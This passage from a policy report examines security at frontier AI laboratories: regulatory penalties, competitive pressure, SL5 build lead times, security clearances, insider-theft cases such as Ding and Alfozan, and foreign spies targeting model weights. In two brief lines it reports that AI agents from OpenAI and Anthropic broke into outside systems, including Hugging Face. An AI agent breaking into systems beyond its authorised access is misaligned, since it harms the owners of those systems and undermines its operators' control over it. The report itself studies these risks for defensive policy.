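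The report gives example fines for the mandatory option. A critical violation would start at $10 million, with perhaps $5 million more for each day it continued, up to a cap of perhaps 2% of annual revenue. Anthropic's revenue over the year to September averaged about $96 million a day, so it would earn back the first $10 million in two and a half hours. At 2%, the cap would be $700 million, which daily fines would take over four months to reach. The regulator could also halt training or deployment until the company fixed the problem, which is by far the more serious threat to a company with this much cash.

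Regulators need staff as well as legal authority. The number of health department investigators enforcing the rules on medical records fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints rose. The Department of Homeland Security left its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants unchanged for more than a decade, and its power to enforce the chemical rules lapsed in 2023. Some electricity companies did not fully follow their industry's voluntary standards until Congress made penalties possible in 2005. A regulator of frontier laboratories would have an easier job than any of these because it would supervise only a handful of them, but it would still have to compete with them for experts.

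### The pressure to ship

Accounts from OpenAI suggest that competition, rather than a lack of money, holds back its security, which weakens the claim that laboratories can become secure by spending more. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with its leaders and board since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and that some concluded management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

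OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and defends itself against insiders, criminals and states. It said its recent actions show that its security programme is working. The five sources are anonymous, and people who warned their employer without effect may remember the response as worse than it was. But DePue made much the same criticism under his own name, and OpenAI's later moves to restrict access and review its tools suggest that its earlier practice was inadequate.

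The largest change came in August 2026, when Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. If that is right, OpenAI has a kind of authority that agencies lack. When OPM attempted a quick fix in 2015, Chaffetz criticized it for awarding the contract without full competition, though he agreed that the agency needed to move fast.

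The move came only after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and Hacktron's researchers broke into OpenAI. Similarly, Katherine Archuleta named IT modernisation as a main priority at her confirmation in 2013, but by Chaffetz's account OPM began planning it only after the breach of March 2014. OpenAI calls its next round of work an "internal security sprint". A sprint can fix many known faults, but someone has to maintain the fixes after the engineers return to product work.

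Economics explains part of this behaviour. Suppose a security measure costs a company *C*, mostly in delay, and lowers the chance of theft by *d*. If a theft would cost the company *L* and everyone else *H*, then:

- the company gains from the measure if *d* × *L* > *C*
- society gains if *d* × (*L* + *H*) > *C*

With invented figures of *d* = 5%, *L* = $20 billion, *H* = $200 billion and *C* = $3 billion, the measure prevents expected losses of $1 billion for the company and $11 billion for society as a whole. A company that considers only its own interest will refuse to spend $3 billion to save $1 billion, however much cash it has. Mitch and colleagues found this reasoning behind the rules for nuclear and chemical plants, where the public bears most of the harm from a failure.

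Delays hurt AI labs because models age quickly. By the earlier estimate, a model loses about 8% of its competitive value if its release is postponed by one month, and 23% if it is postponed by three. A rule that slows every researcher a little can therefore cost a lab far more than its security team's salaries. Agencies face deadlines too, but OPM had no rival that would take its place if it processed background checks more slowly.

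Anthropic disclosed in its share-offering filing that it delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express. The delay is better evidence of its priorities than a budget would be, although it comes from the company's own account to investors. The filing also shows the pressure to move quickly. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, and it will not slow down alone. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warns in the filing that this use of AI could make its models' abilities grow faster than its safety measures.

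Private ownership has not guaranteed good security either. At the 2015 hearing, Elijah Cummings asked why USIS, a background-check contractor that had also been breached, had paid its executives millions in bonuses instead of investing in adequate protection.

### Lead times

Even a laboratory that wants the best protection cannot buy it quickly. Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies cannot add the slowest items in their draft SL5 standard at short notice. They want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. To have that choice, a laboratory has to start now on three things:

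- **Buildings.** The protected areas need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio emissions and, normally, no windows. Builders have to include most of this from the start.
- **Chips.** AI processors need security features that keep the weights safe even if an attacker controls the rest of the server or has the hardware in hand. Designers must add these before the chip goes into production. The draft notes that Nvidia's Blackwell processors still rely on a separate chip for some of this protection, and that commercial designs do not cover physical attacks.
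- **Staff.** Two fully vetted people must be present in a protected area at all times, and the company needs an organisation to vet and monitor them.

Money helps most with the chips, if a company spends it early. Anthropic has committed $111 billion to Google's cloud, $110 billion to Amazon's and $31 billion to Microsoft's, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi. A customer that large can ask for far more while a chip is being designed than after manufacturing has started, when it can ask for very little. Anthropic's cash grew more than sixfold in six months, but making a new processor takes longer than that, however much a company spends.

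Some of the requirements also slow daily work. Inside the draft's Weight Enclaves, researchers could not write and run code interactively, and every program would have to be tested and digitally signed before it could run. A laboratory that could afford the buildings might still decide that it cannot work this way. Thiergart and colleagues partly avoid the problem by allowing faster experiments on the wider isolated network, away from the weights.

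The schedule is tight. The draft notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, the stage at which the draft's protections would matter most. The think tank IFP has proposed that the White House coordinate the Pentagon, the NSA, the Energy Department and other agencies to make SL5 possible within two to three years, about as long as the laboratories have.

Official standards are not ready either. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's SL2 to SL4 with five existing rulebooks and found that several, including limits on outgoing data, had no detailed standard. They wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to fill the gaps. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop (NIST, 2026) includes sessions on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for AI data centres. A company that orders buildings and chips before these are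 final may build to the wrong specification, but waiting could mean not being ready by 2028.

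## Personnel vetting and insiders

The security clearance is the most thorough vetting in the United States, but a company cannot buy clearances for its staff. The government clears only people who need classified information for their work, and commercial model weights are not classified. A laboratory with defence contracts can get some of its staff cleared, but not everyone who trains its models.

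### How a security clearance works

The process has four stages, and the last continues for as long as the person holds the clearance.

1. **Questionnaire.** Standard Form 86 runs to more than 100 pages. It asks about homes and jobs over the past ten years, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use, arrests and some kinds of mental health treatment. Lying on it is a crime. The files that intruders copied from OPM included forms like these.
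2. **Investigation.** Investigators compare the answers with police, court and credit records. For a top-secret clearance they also interview the applicant and people who know them, such as neighbours and colleagues.
3. **Adjudication.** Officials weigh the results against 13 guidelines, which cover matters such as foreign influence, money troubles, alcohol and past carelessness with protected information. If they are still in doubt, the rules tell them to refuse.
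4. **Continuous vetting.** The government used to repeat the investigation every five years for top secret and every ten for secret. It now runs automated checks of criminal, financial and other records throughout. Holders also have to report foreign travel and some foreign contacts.

The CIA, the NSA and some other agencies add a polygraph test, which records breathing, blood pressure and sweating while the person answers questions. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, describes a hypothetical test of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail nearly 1,600 loyal employees. If it were set to fail only about 40 loyal employees, it would miss eight of the spies. Supporters reply that these figures leave out the confessions people often make during the interview.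 But Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow for nine years, passed two polygraphs in that time.

People with a clearance may read a document at that level only if they need it for their job, a rule known as need-to-know. The rule works badly for computer administrators, who can often open files that have nothing to do with their own work.

Criminal law backs up the vetting. Someone who deliberately keeps or passes on national defence information can get ten years in prison for each count, and someone who passes it to a foreign government can get life.

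### Cleared insiders who took data anyway

Edward Snowden, Jack Teixeira and Joshua Schulte all held top-secret clearances, and all three had technical jobs that gave them unusually wide access.

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of classified documents in 2013. A company called USIS had carried out his last reinvestigation in 2011. The Justice Department accused USIS of passing off at least 665,000 unfinished investigations as complete, and OPM's inspector general said there may have been problems with Snowden's. Nobody has shown that a better investigation would have stopped him. By his own account he acted on principle, which a credit check cannot detect.

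Teixeira, a 21-year-old who maintained computer networks for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret documents to an online chat group from 2022 until his arrest in April 2023. His superiors had caught him looking at intelligence he did not need and had told him to stop. The Air Force's inspector general found that some of these superiors deliberately did not tell security officials what they knew. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, and a judge sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison.

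Schulte, the CIA programmer behind the Vault 7 leak, quarrelled bitterly with a colleague and with his managers before he took the files from a network that the agency barely monitored. The CIA polygraphs its applicants, so he must have passed at least one test. But he joined in 2010 and stole the files in 2016, and no hiring test could have detected a grievance that did not yet exist. A judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, partly for possessing images of child sexual abuse.

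In two of the three cases, managers saw warning signs and did too little about them. A laboratory can watch for angry or oddly curious employees as well as an agency can, without any special powers.

No court found that any of the three worked for a foreign state, so they are better evidence about leakers than about spies. Ana Montes is a more worrying example. Cuban intelligence recruited her before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and she spied there for 16 years. She passed the background investigation and, later, a polygraph.

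### How often cleared people betray their employers

Known espionage is rare relative to the number of people eligible for classified information, even if cases like these make clearances look worthless. Katherine Herbig, who studied espionage for a Defense Department research centre, counted 209 known American cases in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), or about three a year. The government counted more than four million eligible people in the late 2010s, which would make the yearly rate about one in 1.3 million.

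This number is certainly too low for the people who matter. It includes only those who got caught, and the best spies take a long time to catch. Robert Hanssen sold FBI secrets to Moscow, with breaks, for some 22 years. It also divides by everyone with a clearance, although many holders never see anything a foreign service would pay for. A better estimate would be:

yearly rate = known cases per year ÷ (share of cases caught × people with something worth stealing)

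Nobody knows either of the numbers in the brackets. With invented values for both, the rate comes out as follows:

| Share of cases caught | If all 4 million matter | If only 5% of them matter |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 66,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 130,000 | 1 in 6,600 |
| 1% | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 660 |

The highest rate is 2,000 times the lowest. The rates are also less reliable because the number of clearance holders has changed a lot since 1947, and some people in Herbig's cases had no clearance.

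Even with a precise rate of betrayal, we could not tell how much vetting lowers it, because nobody gives secrets to a large group of unvetted people for comparison. As a rough calculation, suppose adjudicators refuse 5% of applicants, and those they refuse are ten times as likely as the rest to betray secrets. Without vetting, the average rate would be 0.95 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 times the rate among those who pass, so refusing them removes 31% of betrayals. If they are 100 times as likely, it removes 83%. The calculation leaves out people whom vetting may deter from applying. Still, unless adjudicators are extremely good at spotting future traitors, refusing a few applicants cannot reduce betrayal tenfold. Penalties, monitoring and the need-to-know rule probably also prevent many betrayals, and a company can copy some of these measures.

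### What a laboratory may do

A private employer's powers are much weaker before hiring than after it.

| | Cleared government work | A laboratory in California |
|---|---|---|
| Background check | Compulsory, with interviews of people who know the applicant | Allowed with written consent; criminal records only after a conditional job offer |
| Credit records | Checked continuously | Allowed only for some jobs, including those with access to trade secrets |
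| Polygraph | Routine at some agencies | Federal law forbids it for nearly all private hiring |
| Citizenship | Required, with rare exceptions | Usually unlawful as a condition of employment |
| Life outside work | Staff must report foreign travel and some contacts | The company can ask staff to report suspicious approaches |
| Monitoring at work | Allowed | Allowed on company systems and premises, with notice |
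| Penalty for taking secrets | Prison, under espionage law | Dismissal, a lawsuit, or prosecution for theft of trade secrets |

Federal immigration law bars most employers from rejecting refugees, people granted asylum and recent permanent residents because they are not citizens, unless a law, executive order or government contract requires citizenship. People on temporary visas do not have this protection, so a company may decline to sponsor visas. But civil rights law protects everyone from discrimination by national origin. A laboratory could not refuse sponsorship only to applicants from China, or deny Chinese-born engineers access to the weights while giving it to their colleagues, unless legally required to.

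In 2023 the Justice Department sued the rocket company SpaceX, alleging that it had turned away job applicants who were refugees or had been granted asylum by wrongly claiming that export law required it. The department dropped the case in 2025.

Once a laboratory has hired someone, the law leaves it fairly free to restrict and monitor that person's access. The laboratory can sort its systems into access tiers, record who opens what, and require a second person to approve anything risky. The NSA announced a two-person rule for its system administrators after Snowden's leak. A laboratory's controls apply to everybody, so they raise no question of discrimination. They also work against someone who turns hostile years after joining.

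OpenAI was slow to use access tiers. Five people told Reuters that the company used to keep much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub, a code-hosting site, and that staff worried a determined intruder or insider could find important details there. OpenAI and one of the five said the company has since restricted access to sensitive work, according to The Indian Express.

### International recruitment and moves between rivals

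OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals, and much of the world's top AI talent comes from China. Several Trump administration officials have called the employment of Chinese nationals a security weakness, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story carried by Mint. This concern does not apply to an agency that hires only citizens.

Their strongest argument is that a government can threaten the relatives of someone who works abroad, and even a loyal employee may give in. But such an employee is the target of a crime, and they are less likely to ask for help if the laboratory treats them as a suspect.

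Citizenship is also a poor guide to who will steal. Snowden, Teixeira and Schulte were all American citizens, as were Ames, Hanssen and Montes. Ahmad Abouammo, also an American citizen, worked at Twitter and gave Saudi Arabia private data about critics of its government for hundreds of thousands of dollars. A jury convicted him in 2022, and he was sentenced to 42 months in prison. Foreign services evidently recruit whoever has access. A laboratory that excluded foreigners would lose a large part of its research staff, some of them to competitors abroad, and would still have to guard against theft by the remaining staff.

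Employees moving between companies are a more ordinary source of leaks. California does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor, so a researcher can go directly from one laboratory to another. OpenAI and Apple are in litigation over claims that departing employees took confidential files. xAI sued an engineer who had left for OpenAI, and it also sued OpenAI. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a federal judge dismissed the suit against OpenAI because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used xAI's secrets.

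AI researchers who change jobs mostly threaten algorithmic insights, because nobody can memorize a terabyte of weights. Government employees change jobs too, but a former CIA officer who tells a new employer what they worked on risks prison, while a former AI researcher who describes a training method in conversation risks a lawsuit if someone finds out.

### Linwei Ding and Google's files

Linwei Ding is the only person a jury has convicted in the recent AI cases. He is a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and became a US permanent resident in 2021. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied confidential files from Google's network to his personal cloud account.

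A former Google engineer took more than 2,000 pages about the chips, networking equipment and software that Google's data centres use to train and run large models, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The department's description does not mention model weights. That many pages would be a tiny fraction of the size of a weights file, so a cap on outgoing data would not have stopped him.

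While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors said that he did not tell Google about either company and that he had an intern use his identity card so that he would seem to be in the office while he was in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives these details. The original indictment said that Google first noticed unauthorised uploads in December 2023, more than 18 months after they began.

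The court's view of the case has changed twice since the verdict.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | A jury finds Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft |
| 20 August | Judge Vince Chhabria throws out the espionage convictions and upholds the other seven |
| 1 September | Chhabria sentences Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison |

A conviction for economic espionage requires proof that the thief meant to benefit a foreign government or knew the theft would. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains that Chhabria found too little evidence of either. His ruling concerned what Ding knew or intended during the months he was copying the files. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme later, at the end of 2023, and promised in his application to help China match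 the world's best computing power.

Many accounts of the case are out of date. The October *Wall Street Journal* story still says Ding gave the material to China, but the surviving convictions establish only that he stole trade secrets.

Chhabria has described the theft in ways that are hard to reconcile. In August he called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing twelve days later, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort". In August he may have been referring to Ding's attempts to profit from the files, whereas the copying went on steadily for a year.

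Ding's sentence was harsher than the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and his lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. His sentence was still much shorter than Teixeira's 15 years, so if the threat of prison deters insiders, it protects agencies much more than laboratories. The State Department has also sanctioned Ding's business network, and he is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

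A stricter check at hiring would probably have missed Ding. Prosecutors say he began stealing three years after he joined, around when the first start-up began to court him.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the recorder at OpenAI

The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan is at an earlier stage, and he has pleaded not guilty. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October 2026. Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had been a permanent resident since 2020 and an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025.

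On 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room. Investigators believe someone had put it there about two days earlier. According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, the criminal complaint alleges that:

- cameras placed Alfozan near the room several times, although he was not authorised to enter it
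- he searched internally for information about meeting rooms and executives' whereabouts
- on 5 October he went into the room and checked behind the television
- security staff found a second, similar recorder in his bag later that day

Prosecutors have charged him only with intercepting or trying to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign state. OpenAI said on X that it had seen no sign that he improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

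But prosecutors have stressed his connections to Saudi Arabia. According to a court filing described by The Indian Express, he looked up which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, and a member of the Saudi royal family was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. This is consistent with gathering information for someone else, but also with considering a job.

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first kept Alfozan in custody and later ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, quoted in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

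A week before the release hearing, prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. At the hearing, they said that one of his devices held 540 recordings, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and that his computer contained trade-secret material. An OpenAI engineer could have good reasons to keep such material on a computer, so the recordings matter more. If the number is right, some of them may long predate the device that staff found so quickly. His lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory".

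On 25 November prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, arguing that his extensive communications with Saudi officials gave him a reason to flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that prosecutors were due to argue the motion on 3 December. His trial is set for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

Whatever the verdict, the case is weak evidence about how often laboratories employ hostile insiders. Randy Watt, who runs a firm that sells threat assessments, told the *Wall Street Journal* that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", but he gave no basis for the number. A single case is statistically compatible with a true rate about 40 times lower, or nearly six times higher, than the observed rate.

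### False applicants and hires from intelligence agencies

Some insiders apply for jobs already intending to steal. In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic says it has been targeted by "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects this to continue. It also warns that outsiders could pressure employees to share sensitive data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The statement about false applicants describes something that has already happened, although companies also have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk before selling shares. In that statement, Anthropic does not give a number, name a country or say whether anyone was hired.

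An ordinary background check is weak against an applicant using a stolen identity, because it confirms only that the person named on the form has a clean record. In 2024 KnowBe4, an American security company, hired a software engineer who had passed a background check and four video interviews. He was a North Korean using a stolen American identity, and KnowBe4 found out only when his work laptop began loading malware. Most known schemes like this are North Korean and mainly aim to earn wages. A clearance investigator who interviews an applicant's old neighbours would be much harder to fool, but a laboratory can defend itself at little cost by meeting candidates in person and comparing them with their documents.

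The laboratories have also hired people who used to do this work for the government, as *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports in its summary of a *Financial Times* investigation. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, has been its head of corporate security since August 2025, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its staff, and it told the newspaper that it has strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring.

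Physical access has become stricter too. OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Training is the cheapest measure. OpenAI warns staff about strangers who befriend them at a playground, offer them money or try to seduce them. It also tells employees to wipe whiteboards and not to wear the company's logo outside. Anthropic and Google employees have received similar warnings, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

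Former intelligence officers know how foreign services choose and approach their targets, which few technology companies understood until recently. But they lose their legal powers when they change jobs, so they cannot read an applicant's government file or tap a phone. Outsiders also cannot measure the results of their work, because the descriptions of it come from the companies and from people familiar with the companies' plans.

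### Fewer people or better vetting

A laboratory that cannot vet as well as an agency can still give fewer people access. If each person has the same yearly chance *p* of becoming a hostile insider, the formula used earlier for ways into a network also gives the chance that a group of *n* people contains at least one in a given year:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

This example uses *p* = 0.1%, which is illustrative but close to the most pessimistic estimate given above for clearance holders. A group of 50 might be the engineers who can read the weights, while 5,000 is nearly all of Anthropic's staff. The last column assumes that weaker vetting makes each person five times as risky.

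| People with access | *p* = 0.1% | Weaker vetting: *p* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 22% |
| 500 | 39% | 92% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

Fifty poorly vetted people are much safer than 5,000 well vetted ones. The two groups would be equally dangerous only if each of the 50 had about a 9.5% chance per year of becoming an insider threat, 95 times the chance for each of the 5,000. As a rule of thumb, cutting the number of people outweighs weaker vetting whenever it reduces headcount by a larger factor than the weaker vetting increases each person's risk.

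Laboratories have an advantage over agencies in protecting model weights from insiders, because few of their staff need to read the weights. Algorithmic insights are more exposed, because hundreds or thousands of staff have access to them without security clearances.

Two-person approval adds a lot of protection in a small group. If a theft needs two hostile insiders, the chance that a group of 50 contains them is about 0.12% a year at *p* = 0.1%, compared with 4.9% if it needs only one. In a group of 5,000, the chance of having two is still 96%, although they would also have to find each other and be able to approve the same request.

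The formula is weakest in assuming that *p* stays the same when *n* falls. That is reasonable for someone like Schulte, who turned against his employer without outside help. But a foreign service targets people with access, so if only 50 people can reach the weights, it will concentrate on those 50. Suppose it makes enough attempts to recruit an average of *k* people a year, whatever the group's size. Then *p* = *k*/*n*, and the chance of at least one recruit is about 1 − e^(−k), which does not depend on *n*. With *k* = 0.05, that chance is about 5% for both groups.

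Limiting access to a small group still helps against a foreign intelligence service. A laboratory can regularly interview 50 people, watch their access closely and help them if someone threatens their families, but it could not do this for 5,000. But the count has to include everyone who can reach a copy, including any cloud partner staff with that access, and no frontier laboratory publishes that number.

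## How much attackers want the target

How hard a foreign service tries to recruit those 50 people depends on how much it wants what they can access. This is attacker priority, which is separate from capability, the most the state could do if it tried its hardest. Russia's best hackers, for example, have the same skills whether or not Russia assigns them to target Anthropic.

A breach shows only that the attacker tried hard enough to get in. The OPM files were extremely useful to a foreign intelligence service, but OPM let users log in with only a password, so the intruders had little need for their best methods. The breach therefore doesn't show how much effort they would have made if OPM had been better defended. Breaches of easy or unimportant targets understate what a state could do to a target it made its top priority.

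Suppose a state makes a top-priority effort against a laboratory with probability π, and an ordinary effort otherwise:

P(theft) = (1 − π) × P(success with ordinary effort) + π × P(success with top-priority effort)

If, for illustration, ordinary efforts succeed 20% of the time and exceptional efforts 80%, the chance of theft is 26% when the probability of an exceptional effort (π) is 10%, and 74% when π is 90%. The agency breaches mostly provide evidence about how often ordinary efforts succeed, so estimating π requires evidence about what states want.

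### Two opposite inferences

Some people conclude that laboratories are worse off than OPM was. OPM probably lost its files to a standard state operation, whereas a laboratory could attract a top-priority one. Others conclude that laboratories are no worse off than the CIA or the NSA, which foreign intelligence services have treated as top targets for decades and which still seem to keep most of their secrets.

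Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official under George W. Bush, told a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July 2026 that foreign services would always want the intelligence agencies' secrets. But he said that China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), its main civilian spy agency, would now be "looking at frontier model companies".

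The two inferences are compatible, because one compares laboratories with OPM and the other with intelligence agencies. The second is less reassuring than it sounds, because the CIA and the NSA built their defences over decades of being targeted, while most laboratories have had a few years. An intelligence agency can also survive a partial loss, whereas a laboratory loses control of a model once an attacker has one complete copy of its weights. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen did severe damage, but neither could hand over everything his agency knew.

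NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, directs agencies to help willing AI companies protect their technology, including by vetting personnel. But Defense One noted in July that the White House had no dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI like the one it had ordered for quantum research. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, told the same hearing that the focus on terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies in American firms.

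### Evidence of state interest

The best public evidence of an attacker's own priorities concerns chips. Buckley and Barnes report in *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal* that China's Ministry of State Security has made it a priority to obtain advanced AI chips and gather intelligence about them. Their sources are anonymous current and former officials from governments outside China. The minister, Chen Yixin, created a team that reports directly to him for this work, and the campaign has run for at least two years. In April 2026, Chen wrote in a Communist Party journal about technologies that China cannot get by "asking, buying or pleading".

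A team that reports to the minister is good evidence of what attackers prioritize, because it shows where a spy agency assigns its people. However, this team's known task is to get hardware, and the story gives no evidence of a comparable team for model weights. The emphasis on chips suggests that China considers them a more serious shortage than weights.

The broadest account of spying on the laboratories is the New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s A.I. Giants Have Become Prize Targets for Spies* (2026), published on 2 December. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) summarises the investigation, which draws on court records and more than 20 interviews. The *Times* found that spies were targeting AI companies more often and more aggressively. It traced them to Russia and the Persian Gulf states as well as China, and found that corporate competitors were also spying.

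In one case, a woman approached an engineer from Google's AI division at a New York gym, claimed to come from a town near his, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He reported her, and Google's security team later told him she was most likely a spy. A member of that team estimated that suspected seduction attempts had nearly doubled in a year. Many involved AI division staff, according to Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*.

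The estimate comes from one person. Google had also been warning its staff about such approaches, and those warnings would produce more reports even if the number of spies stayed the same. Official figures show a much smaller change. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency counted about 2,900 foreign attempts to get sensitive information or technology from cleared contractors and universities in fiscal 2025, roughly 7% more than the year before. Over the same period, reports of suspicious contacts fell by about a third. These figures cover all defence technology, so attempts against AI companies could still have risen sharply.

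CrowdStrike, which sells protection against cyberattacks, found that states and criminals both targeted technology more than any other sector in the year to March 2026, according to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială, noul front al spionajului*. But hackers often break into technology companies to reach those companies' customers. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike executive, told The Washington Times (2026) that AI capabilities are "the prize adversaries are after". The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected CrowdStrike's findings.

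American officials say much the same. FBI director Kash Patel called the protection of AI secrets "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities", according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. This is only indirect evidence of what attackers want, though. The administration's actions have also been inconsistent. Six people told the *Times* that it had disbanded a technology-theft strike force that had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. The White House replied that counterintelligence arrests rose by 42% in 2025.

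Anthropic's hiring suggests that it takes the threat seriously. It recruited 33 counterintelligence staff in the first ten and a half months of 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and 9 in 2024, according to figures from the data company Revelio Labs published in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala. Anthropic was growing fast, so part of the increase would have happened even if the threat had not changed.

Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, says he is 90% certain that spies are already inside the big laboratories, according to NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley*. He has given no public evidence for this opinion. Among 10,000 employees, a 90% chance of at least one spy requires a rate of about one spy per 4,300 employees. That rate is not absurd for companies that attract this much attention, but outsiders cannot check it. A spy may also have no access to the model weights, for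 example if they work in sales.

### Khanna's letters and the known thefts

Members of Congress have tried to find out whether anyone has stolen weights. In April 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies, arguing that stolen weights are more like a finished product than a blueprint. They asked each company to say by 26 May whether it can robustly protect its weights from China and how many people have privileged access to them (*Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026).

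Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, sent letters dated 30 September to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their models' weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that a theft by China could wipe out America's lead in AI with a single click. A click could start the transfer, but it would take weeks or months on a network that strictly limits outgoing data.

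In a Reuters story about the letters, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Alper writes that there are few known cases of malicious actors stealing model weights. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. None appears to have published an answer to Khanna or the senators since, though they may have replied privately.

Companies sometimes answer such questions. After dozens of members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic in August about the break-ins by their AI agents, both supplied some information. Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) complains that neither gave enough. But the companies had already disclosed those incidents, whereas a list of attempts to steal their model weights would be new information. A company might withhold such a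 list to avoid showing attackers which attempts it had noticed.

The small number of known thefts is mildly reassuring about criminals, who usually try to sell what they steal or demand a ransom, but much less reassuring about intelligence services, which have strong reasons to keep their thefts secret.

### Reasons to want weights less

A state would have little reason to mount a top-priority operation to steal a model's weights if it could easily get a good enough substitute. Whether it can depends on the model. The hardest model to replace is one that its developer withholds because of its hacking ability, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026.

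Distillation is the most obvious substitute for stealing weights. A joint report by Republican committee chairmen, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. According to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026), Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a think tank, told a House hearing in April that leading researchers consistently gave him two reasons for China's rapid advance, neither of which was stolen weights: distillation and access to American chips.

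At the same hearing, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute said that the United States could not protect its weights "if the CCP decides to steal them". His statement is about capability and leaves open whether China has made that decision.

Distillation may have helped Chinese models catch up, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models in late 2026 scored about as well as American models had six and a half months earlier. Researchers who considered only computing power, of which the United States has about 16 times as much, expected a gap of about 13 months. The think tank IFP estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap. If IFP simply attributed the whole difference to distillation, its estimate understates the contribution of Chinese engineers, who are good at getting more out of fewer chips.

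The six-and-a-half-month lag is an average over tests of models that outsiders can use. It is weak evidence that no Chinese company has been running stolen American weights, since a company that had them would not need to trail by half a year. A spy agency that kept a stolen model for itself would not affect the test scores.

Rivals cannot distill a model they cannot query, such as Mythos. Distillation therefore gives a state no reason to avoid stealing Mythos, and the lack of that alternative may make theft more attractive.

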